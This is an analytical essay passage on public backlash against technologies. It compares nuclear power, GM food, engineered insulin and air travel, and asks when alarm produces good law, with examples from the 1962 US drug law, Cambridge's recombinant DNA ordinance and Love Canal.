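By the time Slovic placed nuclear power at the far end of his hazard map, American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and opposition to nuclear power was already older than the map. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report by a research agency of the US Congress, the commission's 1957 worst case for a small hypothetical reactor was 3,400 deaths. In 1964 it began a new study of a reactor six times as powerful, and the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths. The commission told Congress about this in a short letter and did not publish the results.

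The researchers could not work out how likely such an accident was, so the figure of 45,000 is by itself a poor measure of the risk. But critics saw the letter as an attempt to hide the facts, and the story later damaged trust in the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Households near planned reactors, like those near planned data centres, had some collective control. Opponents could object at licensing hearings, sue, and in some states force a public vote. In 1976 they lost all seven state referendums on restricting nuclear power. They still got part of what they wanted in California, where legislators blocked new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste, to prevent a stricter proposal from passing. By the end of 1978, Vermont, Maine, Montana and Wisconsin also had restrictions, and new reactors in Maine and Montana needed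 voters' approval.

Orders for reactors had collapsed by then, from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. The article gives mostly economic reasons. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and tighter regulation. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that power from a new nuclear plant was expected to be only about 10% cheaper than coal power over the plant's lifetime, an advantage that a single badly run project could wipe out.

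Opposition may still have contributed by causing delays. Time reports that safety and environmental concerns had stretched the average construction time from about seven years to twelve. Suppose a utility spends $1.2 billion in equal yearly amounts and pays 10% interest. It owes about $1.63 billion if the plant takes seven years and about $2.14 billion if it takes twelve, even if the design doesn't change. Opponents could therefore make a plant a bad investment just by slowing it down. It is much harder to say how much of the delay came from them and how much from poor management and unfinished designs.

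### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to lose its cooling water. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and he lifted the advice on 9 April. People in the area received far less radiation from the accident than they get in a year from natural and medical sources.

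Before the accident at Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power mostly objected to where reactors were built, the waste, and decisions they could not influence. The accident made people doubt that reactors could be controlled, because trained staff had not understood their own reactor. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, majority support for nuclear power disappeared after the accident and had not returned by 1984. At least half of Americans expected more such accidents, and a majority believed that officials had understated the danger. People lost confidence in the control of reactors and in officials at the same time, so the polls can't show which loss turned them against nuclear power.

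President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It found that mechanical faults started the accident and human errors made it much worse. It called for a new regulatory agency with strict standards, but warned that a company could meet every regulation and still be unsafe. It said the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". Carter kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave its chairman more power. The NRC held up new operating licences for months, then made utilities retrain their operators, improve their control rooms and prepare evacuation plans with state and local governments.

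The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations soon after the accident because companies recognised that another serious accident anywhere in the world could put them all out of business (Brookings, 2016). Experienced staff from other utilities inspect each plant, and the institute grades it and reports privately to the company's chief executive. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, though the NRC's new rules and growing experience must have helped too. Self-policing suited this industry unusually well because every utility stood to lose from the worst operator's mistakes and few competed for the same customers.

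These reforms did not fix every safety problem. Since 1973 the industry had argued that the chance of a reactor's emergency shutdown system failing was negligible, and the NRC had delayed a rule requiring extra equipment. In February 1983 the system failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey.

The requirement for evacuation plans also gave residents collective control that they could use to block a plant, though probably nobody intended this. Local governments had no authority over reactor safety, but a utility now needed a workable evacuation plan. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that the area around the Shoreham reactor could not be evacuated and refused to take part in the planning. The utility finished the plant but never ran it commercially, and local customers paid for much of it through their electricity bills.

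*Three Mile Island*, a history by J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, calls the 1979 accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation, which seems right. It had less effect on reactor construction. Brookings says utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders in its aftermath, while POWER, a trade magazine, counts 100 units delayed or cancelled by 1983 and traces the trouble to weak demand and financing problems in the early 1970s. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a review on the website of the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, concludes that the accident added some cost and delay to trends already well under way. It notes that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

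### Germany's exit

West Germans had less say over reactors than Americans in the 1970s, and their protests were more confrontational. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. A court stopped construction for a time, and the utility never built the reactor. Veterans of such protests helped found the Green party, which entered the national parliament in 1983. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Social Democrats also called for ending nuclear power. The two parties governed together from 1998, agreed on a phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and made it law in 2002.

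In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Less than five months later, reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down. Merkel, a physicist, told parliament that the disaster had shown that even a country as technically advanced as Japan could not safely control the risks. Her government immediately took the oldest reactors offline. Eight reactors never restarted, and parliament set 2022 as the end date for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies.

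Merkel's argument about controllability probably reflected what many voters felt. But the accident in Japan had not made any German reactor less safe, and other governments drew different conclusions from it. Merkel also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the accident, and her party lost power there to a Green-led coalition after almost six decades in office. The 2011 decision mostly restored the old law's timetable. Fukushima therefore explains why Germany reversed the extension so fast and closed eight reactors early, but the exit itself resulted more from thirty years of party politics.

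#### The cost in lives

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the early closures. They used hourly data on power plants and a machine learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from extra deaths caused by air pollution. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes their figure of 1,100 deaths a year.

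Those numbers imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death. Many of the people air pollution kills are old or already ill, so counting lost years of life instead of deaths could give a much lower total. Halving the value per death would cut the $12 billion by about a third. In the version Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022, the cost was lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but deaths from pollution still made up most of it.

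Defenders of the exit also argue that it helped win support for wind and solar power, which later replaced coal, and that a model of how existing plants would have run can't capture this effect. They add that the government could have closed coal plants first, so the deaths result from burning coal, not from closing reactors. That is a fair criticism of German policy, but the smoke still harmed the people who breathed it. Closing the reactors also reduced the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, but in their first version, Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of the accident and waste costs avoided were far smaller than $12 billion. At €3 billion the margin is thinner, though they still conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the accident risk significantly for the exit to be worthwhile.

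The exact toll is uncertain, but closing those reactors while coal plants had spare capacity very probably killed more people than it saved. The figure of 1,100 deaths doesn't apply to the 2023 closures, because Germany had far more wind and solar power by then.

Coal is a difficult case for the view that lost control explains the German anti-nuclear movement. People living downwind of a coal plant did not choose the smoke, can't avoid it and can't do much about its effects, and the same is true of radiation from a damaged reactor. Yet coal's health effects never provoked a movement of comparable size, probably because coal was familiar, killed people one at a time, and employed voters whose unions had influence in the Social Democratic party.

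### Why France kept its reactors

France is evidence against the idea that public resistance is strongest where people have least control. In 1974 the government committed to a large programme of nuclear reactors without a vote in parliament, and a state-owned utility built them. Tens of thousands of people protested in 1977 against a reactor at Creys-Malville, and one man died in clashes with the police. The programme went ahead except at a few sites, such as Plogoff in Brittany, and reactors now supply roughly two-thirds of French electricity.

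*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), by the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, explained such differences by how easily outsiders could get a hearing through parties, parliament or official procedures, and by how well the state could carry out its policies. The comparison covered four democracies before Chernobyl.

| Country | Can outsiders get a hearing? | Can the state carry out its policy? | Main forms of protest | Result by the mid-1980s |
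|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Party politics and a referendum | A cap on reactors and a planned exit |
| United States | Yes | With difficulty | Hearings, lawsuits and state votes | Delay and tighter rules |
| West Germany | Rarely | With difficulty | Site occupations, demonstrations and lawsuits | Delay and stalemate |
| France | Rarely | Yes | Demonstrations and clashes | Almost no change |

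On this account, a lack of collective control affects how people protest more than whether they do. When officials won't listen, people protest in the streets, and they win concessions only if courts, regional governments or divided authorities can block the policy. In France, the state faced few such obstacles. Americans had more collective control and used quieter methods, but their lawsuits and hearings could delay a plant for years.

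However, Kitschelt's scheme has only one country for each combination, so it can't rule out other explanations. France, for example, had little coal or gas of its own, so it stood to gain more from reactors than the United States or West Germany did. His two questions also concern features that change slowly, so they can't explain why Germany built reactors in the 1970s and closed them from 2011 under much the same constitution. Sweden has also reversed its policy, abandoning its plan to phase out nuclear power. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, compared 18 countries over the period before Chernobyl and found that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict within the elite and how achievable the movement's goals were. The importance of each factor depended on what the movement was asking for.

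### Genetically modified food in Europe

In March 1996, after ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". That autumn, the first American shipments of soybeans genetically modified to survive weedkiller reached Europe. Traders had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, and soy goes into many processed foods, so shoppers couldn't avoid the modified ones.

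Two British supermarket chains were already selling another GM product, a purée made from GM tomatoes that they had introduced in February 1996. The tins were clearly labelled, and they sold well for more than two years. The contrast with soy is some of the best evidence that control over exposure mattered, since the shoppers and the underlying technology were much the same. However, the purée also cost less than the ordinary kind, while the soy offered shoppers no visible benefit. When opinion turned against GM food in general in 1998 and 1999, the chains withdrew the purée even though it was labelled.

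The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of sweetcorn. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. During the halt, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without justification.

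Many accounts attribute the strength of the European reaction to the BSE scandal, because it had destroyed trust in the officials who declared food safe. The timing fits this explanation, but the differences between countries fit it less well. Britain had by far the most cases of BSE, yet its government was not among the five. Austria had not yet found a case in 1997, when more than 1.2 million people there, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. Austrians had also voted in 1978 against starting up the country's only nuclear power station. It is hard to say whether their opposition to genetic engineering reflects a distinctive view of technology and nature, an influential organic farming sector or simply the experience of winning the earlier vote.

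#### What the European rules did

EU rules from 2003 required labels on food containing or made from GM crops, even when no modified DNA remained, as in refined oil. A product was exempt if GM material made up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient and was there by accident. Suppliers at each stage had to pass on information about GM ingredients so that officials could trace them.

The labels were meant to let shoppers choose, but shoppers rarely had to, because retailers expected customers to avoid labelled products and removed GM ingredients from their own brands. The rules also left out meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed, and European farmers import millions of tonnes of GM soy a year for their animals. Most Europeans therefore eat food that depends on GM crops, and few complain about it. Opposition seems to follow perceived control more closely than actual control.

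In 2015 the EU let its members ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries did so within months, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. This restored collective control at the national level. Governments no longer had to present political objections as scientific ones, but farmers who wanted the crops could no longer decide for themselves. European farmers grow only one GM crop, a maize, mainly in Spain. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* quotes campaigners who attribute the scarcity of GM crops to opposition from consumers and the market, but the slow approvals and national bans must have contributed.

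The newest law removes some of that control. In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that the 2001 GM rules also covered plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. According to the European Commission, Parliament and the member states adopted separate rules for these plants on 17 June 2026, and the rules will apply from 17 July 2028. *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog, calls the new rules the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

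The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from most of the old rules. Category 2 covers the rest and keeps safety assessments, labels, tracing and countries' right to ban cultivation. A plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes a known insecticide can't be in category 1, so the soybeans of 1996 would not have qualified.

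Bags of category 1 seed must carry a label, but food made from the plants need not. Farmers will be able to choose whether to grow them, while shoppers who want to avoid them will have to buy organic, since organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Organic food could still contain accidental traces of category 1 plants, which won't break the organic rules.

The objections mix control with other worries. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, says that the law massively restricts freedom of choice, and SAFE (2026), a consumer group, objects to the loss of labels and tracing. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, complained instead that nobody knew what the plants might do, as TASR's *PM Fico* (2026) reported. His government and German organic plant breeders have both challenged the law in court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue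 the EU over new GMO rules*. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded that Slovakia, Austria and four other member states voted against the text and three abstained.

Researchers have a rare chance to test whether removing a label provokes more opposition than never having had one, by surveying shoppers now and again after July 2028. The evidence from Vermont covers only the effect of adding labels.

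### American shoppers and people with diabetes

American shoppers had less control over GM food than Europeans did. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat GM food like any other, with no special labels, and by the early 2000s GM plants made up most of the American soybean crop. Vermont briefly required labels, but they became compulsory nationwide only in 2022. Before that, campaigns for labels won few votes, and many shoppers didn't know they were eating GM ingredients. In 2000 campaigners found that some taco shells contained a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals. The makers recalled the shells, but Congress passed no new law.

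Americans probably stayed calm about GM food partly because shoppers did not know they were eating it. Trust in the food regulator, which had not had to admit to anything like BSE, may explain more of this calm. American opponents also had less leverage, because a state could do little beyond labelling, whereas a few European governments could block approvals for a whole continent. American institutions gave opponents of reactors much more influence than opponents of GM soy, so a country's institutions may favour a backlash against one technology and not another.

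Genetically engineered insulin met little resistance on either side of the Atlantic. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) cites it as a well-known achievement of genetic engineering. It is made by bacteria carrying the human gene. American regulators approved it in 1982, and it replaced insulin from pigs and cattle. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, so their only control over exposure was the choice of which kind to take. But the benefit was obvious, and they could adjust their doses with a doctor they usually trusted.

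Engineered insulin did meet some opposition. Some British patients complained in the late 1980s that after switching from animal insulin they no longer noticed the warning signs of low blood sugar. Trials found no clear difference between the two kinds, but patients campaigned for the right to keep the animal version. They were defending a choice they already had, as Brehm's theory of reactance would predict. In Frankfurt, Hoechst applied in the mid-1980s to make engineered insulin, but legal challenges and local opposition delayed production until 1998. Germans with diabetes injected imported engineered insulin throughout. People living near a factory bore whatever risk there was, but only those with diabetes benefited.

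### Technologies that met little resistance

People who study backlashes usually start with cases where one occurred, which makes almost any feature those cases share look like a cause. Suppose 17 of 20 new technologies leave people with little control, and five of the 20 provoke a backlash, all among those 17. A researcher who studies only those five finds a lack of control every time, but one who studies all 20 also finds 12 technologies that gave people little control and caused no backlash. The chance of a backlash is then 29% where people lack control and zero where they don't. In this example, a lack of control makes a backlash more likely, but most technologies that people can't control don't provoke one.

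Commercial flight is the clearest real case of the public accepting a risk it can't control. Passengers can't steer, can't get out and know that a crash will probably kill everyone aboard, and individual accidents make headlines around the world. Some people are terrified of flying, yet no large movement has tried to ban airliners over this lack of control. Passengers choose to fly, they get where they want to go much sooner, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. People who live near airports, however, have fought new runways from London to Tokyo for decades, because they get the noise whether they fly or not.

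The table compares these cases. Some entries are arguable, and the last column describes organised opposition, not how people feel.

| Technology and who is exposed | Control over exposure | Control over outcomes | Benefit to those exposed | Organised resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, passengers | Yes | No | Large and obvious | Very little |
| Airports, neighbours | No | Little | Often small | Strong in many places |
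| Medical X-rays, patients | Mostly | No | Large | Very little |
| Coal plants, people downwind | No | Little | Shared by all users of electricity | Weak for decades |
| Engineered insulin, patients | Little | Partly | Large and obvious | Little |
| GM soy, Americans before labels | Little | No | Hard to see | Mild |
| GM soy, Europeans in 1996 | Little | No | Hard to see | Strong |
| Reactors, neighbours in France | No | No | Shared by all users of electricity | Strong, then weak |
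| Reactors, neighbours in Germany | No | No | Shared by all users of electricity | Strong for decades |

None of the technologies that offer a large benefit to the people exposed met much resistance, whether or not those people had control. People lacked control over their exposure to all the others, but resistance ranged from weak to strong. Lacking control over outcomes seems to matter least, since passengers and X-ray patients routinely accept it. These rows are well-known cases, so knowing how they ended may have influenced how they were chosen and rated. A better test would take a list of technologies from a neutral source, such as an old catalogue of inventions, and have one group of researchers rate control and benefits before another looked up the protests. Nobody seems to have done this on any scale.

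### Control beside benefits, trust and institutions

Loss of control explains what opponents ask for better than it explains how many there are or whether they win. Americans living near reactors asked for voter approval, and Europeans asked for labels on GM food and then for national opt-outs. These measures would all restore some individual control over exposure or some collective control. An opponent who only wanted safer reactors would have had no particular reason to ask for a referendum. But Germans demanded that reactors be closed and many Austrians wanted no GM crops at all, and no amount of choice would have satisfied them.

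Trust best explains when opposition hardened. The public lost confidence in nuclear officials in 1979 and in food officials in 1996, in each case just before opposition hardened, although Austria had turned against both technologies without a scandal or an accident of its own. Benefits best explain why the same public accepts one product and rejects another, as it did with genetically engineered insulin and soy. Institutions best explain why one government gave way to opposition and another did not. For predicting a new law, institutions would probably be the most useful thing to know about, and far more useful than a survey of how powerless people feel.

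Losing control, at least over exposure, seems close to necessary for a lasting backlash, which is difficult to find among people who could easily have avoided the technology. Lost control is therefore a good reason to expect a backlash when a company or government imposes a technology on people who gain little from it, but it is a poor guide to how large the backlash will be. A strong public reaction also does not mean that the danger is large. Germans organised for decades against reactors but put up with coal smoke, which was very probably deadlier in the years after 2011.

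## When public alarm produces good law and when it does not

Public alarm led to an early end to nuclear power in Germany, which probably caused deaths, and to better-trained reactor operators in the United States, which probably saved lives. A law's origin in alarm is therefore a poor guide to its quality. It is more useful to ask whether the law deals with the harm that caused the alarm, whether its burdens are in proportion to that harm, whether officials or lawmakers can revise it as they learn more, and whether it creates a body able to do the learning.

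The list does not include whether the public was calm or well informed, because frightened people are sometimes right. The answers can also conflict, since a rule that officials can easily revise is also easier for an industry to weaken.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. Witnesses described companies that made a small change to an existing drug, patented it, and sold it at a high price with exaggerated claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could do little about this. Since 1938 it had been able to block a drug if its maker had not shown it was safe, but it could not demand proof that the drug worked. Kefauver wrote a bill that aimed, among other things, to lower prices. It lacked enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for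 rare diseases.

The thalidomide disaster revived it. A German company introduced the drug in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until it was banned in November 1961. By then it had deformed thousands of babies. The United States avoided most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, thought the tests inadequate and held up approval.

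The old law had kept thalidomide off the American market, but patients still received it because companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, including 624 who were reportedly pregnant. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies. Doctors had no legal duty to say that the drug was experimental, so patients did not know there was anything to refuse and had no control over their exposure.

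Congress passed a revised bill in October 1962, without most of the measures on prices. The bill required companies to send the FDA a testing plan before giving a new drug to people, and they generally needed participants' consent. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug did what they claimed.

The rules on testing dealt directly with what had gone wrong in the United States. The requirement to prove effectiveness did not, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. That requirement addressed Kefauver's older complaint about misleading claims, but the law did little about his complaint about prices. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would have been on the market if it had cured leukaemia. The agency later approved it for a complication of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

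*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique, calls the 1962 law "regulatory panic". It argues that the law entrenched animal testing even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. The point about rodents is fair, but the drug does cause birth defects in rabbits, and the American failure was careless testing on people, which the law did address.

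### What the drug law cost

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how much of the fall the 1962 law caused. He assumed that companies choose how many drugs to have on the market based on recent spending on doctors and sales of prescriptions, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and the drugs they already have. He fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. The prediction was about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the 1962 law.

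Peltzman's model rests on only fifteen yearly figures, a thin basis for three predictors. The annual number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, though his model accounts for that drop. A comparison with Britain, where the rules were looser, also supports him. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

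Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law, which reduced the number of new drugs, had kept out good and bad drugs alike. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe many useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have stopped once they saw those drugs fail. Sales of the older drugs would then have dropped after a few years, but they hardly did. He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs and $50 million a year from weaker price competition, and saved far less than that by avoiding useless drugs. By his estimate, the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on Americans' spending on medicines.

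His argument depends on doctors learning from experience, and Seidman doubts that they learn much without large controlled trials. A patient who recovers after taking a useless pill looks like a success, so steady sales may mean only that nobody had noticed that the drug didn't work.

Some of Peltzman's own data also count against him. Reviewers for the American Medical Association doubted 16 of 80 drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 (20%), either because the drugs might not work or because something cheaper was as good. They doubted 9 of 94 drugs introduced from 1964 to 1970 (about 10%). Peltzman thought the drop could be chance, since his test put the risk of error at about 7%, but the result is weak support for the view that nothing had improved.

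The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. Its officials said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which he had allowed for, and that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant change. The FDA also maintained that Americans lacked no valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was close to a tautology, because the FDA decided what counted as known.

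Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Britons had and Americans did not. No such example could show many of the losses Peltzman had in mind, which were drugs that nobody had developed. He mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol was an unlucky example, because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

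The pharmacologist William Wardell had more influence on the FDA because he compared particular drugs. He concluded that Britain gained more from getting effective drugs early than it lost through side effects. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because a single sceptical official could block them. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau admitted that some drugs sold abroad offered potential gains, though he rejected repeal of the 1962 law. Wardell testified that the agency had improved markedly.

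The improvement led critics to accuse the FDA of purging its most cautious reviewers. An official inquiry found that managers had used improper methods to sideline them, but that the industry did not dominate the agency. The FDA's commissioner complained that Congress had never held a hearing on a failure to approve a drug. People injured by a bad drug can testify, but people who die for lack of a drug still in trials rarely know that it exists.

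Peltzman's paper also leaves out safety, which was the reason for the alarm. In a longer study he concluded that the law had so far produced no significant safety benefit, and that the country would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide for faster progress. He acknowledged that this was speculative. An economist on the official inquiry thought the evidence could not support a firm judgement about the law's overall effect on consumers, and that seems right. The law very probably delayed some useful drugs, but the figure of 5–10% is far too precise.

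Congress was slow to revise the law. The cost of the new trials made many drugs for rare diseases unprofitable, but Congress did not offer companies tax credits and exclusive sales rights for developing them until 1983. The FDA could learn, but its critics in Congress taught it mainly to fear approving a bad drug. Distillations, a magazine on the history of science, reports that Congress has also repeatedly passed drug reforms without giving the agency enough money to carry them out.

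### Recombinant DNA from Asilomar to Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms, often inside a bacterium that then copies them. In the early 1970s some of the biologists developing the method feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. They doubted that the technology could be controlled and raised the alarm before the public did. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

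In February 1975 about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so the meeting dealt almost entirely with accidents. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how investors were already taking an interest in the research.

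The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and required weakened bacteria for some experiments. But the guidelines applied only to institutions that received federal money.

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a packed hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory to do this work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The city later extended the pause by three months.

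The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He gave no seats to supporters, opponents or specialists. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he reasoned that supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and that the experts were the people who disagreed. He chose residents instead, among them a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor. They could hire scientific consultants and request reports from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

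The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. In December it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some extra precautions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, praised its work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. The council voted nine to none to turn the recommendations into law in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted in favour.

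The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. It banned those that needed more than P3 containment, required laboratories to monitor their workers for unusual illnesses, and put a community representative on each institution's safety committee. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance adopted the federal guidelines "or any amendment thereof", so its rules would change with them, except that a permanent city committee had to approve any NIH decision to relax the precautions for an experiment before it applied in Cambridge.

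That clause soon mattered, because by December 1977 the NIH was holding meetings on relaxing its guidelines. A year later it added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. In January 1980 it lowered the security required for many experiments with the weakened strain of bacteria used in about 80% of studies (dates from Congressional Research Service, 1982). In November 1980 the city council revived the citizens' board to look at commercial manufacturing, and an amended version of the ordinance, with a renamed committee, is still in the city's code.

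The main harm was delay. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who later developed important methods for isolating genes, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy. But Biogen, co-founded by a Harvard biologist who had attended the 1976 hearing, set up in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The ordinance may have helped by making the rules predictable for companies, though two leading universities would have attracted them anyway.

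It is harder to say whether the rules prevented any harm. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls fears of new plagues and irreversible damage to the environment, neither of which happened. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may always have been small. After the rules were relaxed, scientists did far more of this work with less protection, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

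### Love Canal and the dispute over public fear

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, thought public fear was a bad guide for regulators. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described how public fear, detailed laws from Congress and cautious guesses by regulators reinforce one another, so that money goes to small risks while larger ones get little. One of his examples was a waste site in New Hampshire, where a company went to court to avoid spending about $9.3 million to remove the last traces of contamination. Children could already have safely eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year, and the extra work would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

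Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how public fears spread. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When some people talk about a danger, others come to believe in it because they assume the speakers know something, or hide their doubts to avoid looking callous. This talk makes the danger easier to recall, which leads to more talk. Activists, companies and officials can start such a cascade deliberately.

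Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there and sold the land to the school board for $1. After heavy rain in the 1970s, residents complained of smells, black sludge and sick children. The only way they could control their exposure was to abandon their homes. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised them and kept the story in the news, at one point by planning to take coffins to the state capitol. In August 1978 the state agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980 a leaked study reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

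Reviewers later discredited that study, and follow-up work found no abnormal health trends among residents. But in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a much smaller sum spent on diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year.

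Kuran and Sunstein are probably right about the priorities but too confident that the waste was harmless. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in 2011 that babies whose mothers lived within two kilometres of a Superfund site had a 20–25% higher risk of birth defects before the clean-up. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the Environmental Protection Agency had been working on a law before Love Canal made the headlines, so one town's alarm did not produce Superfund by itself. Taylor, a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute, nonetheless called the law "legislating by anecdote". Kuran and Sunstein also accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

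Sunstein later found experimental support for the idea that frightened people ignore probabilities. In one experiment in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), people read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause. They would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. A regulator who based spending on those answers would waste a great deal of money.

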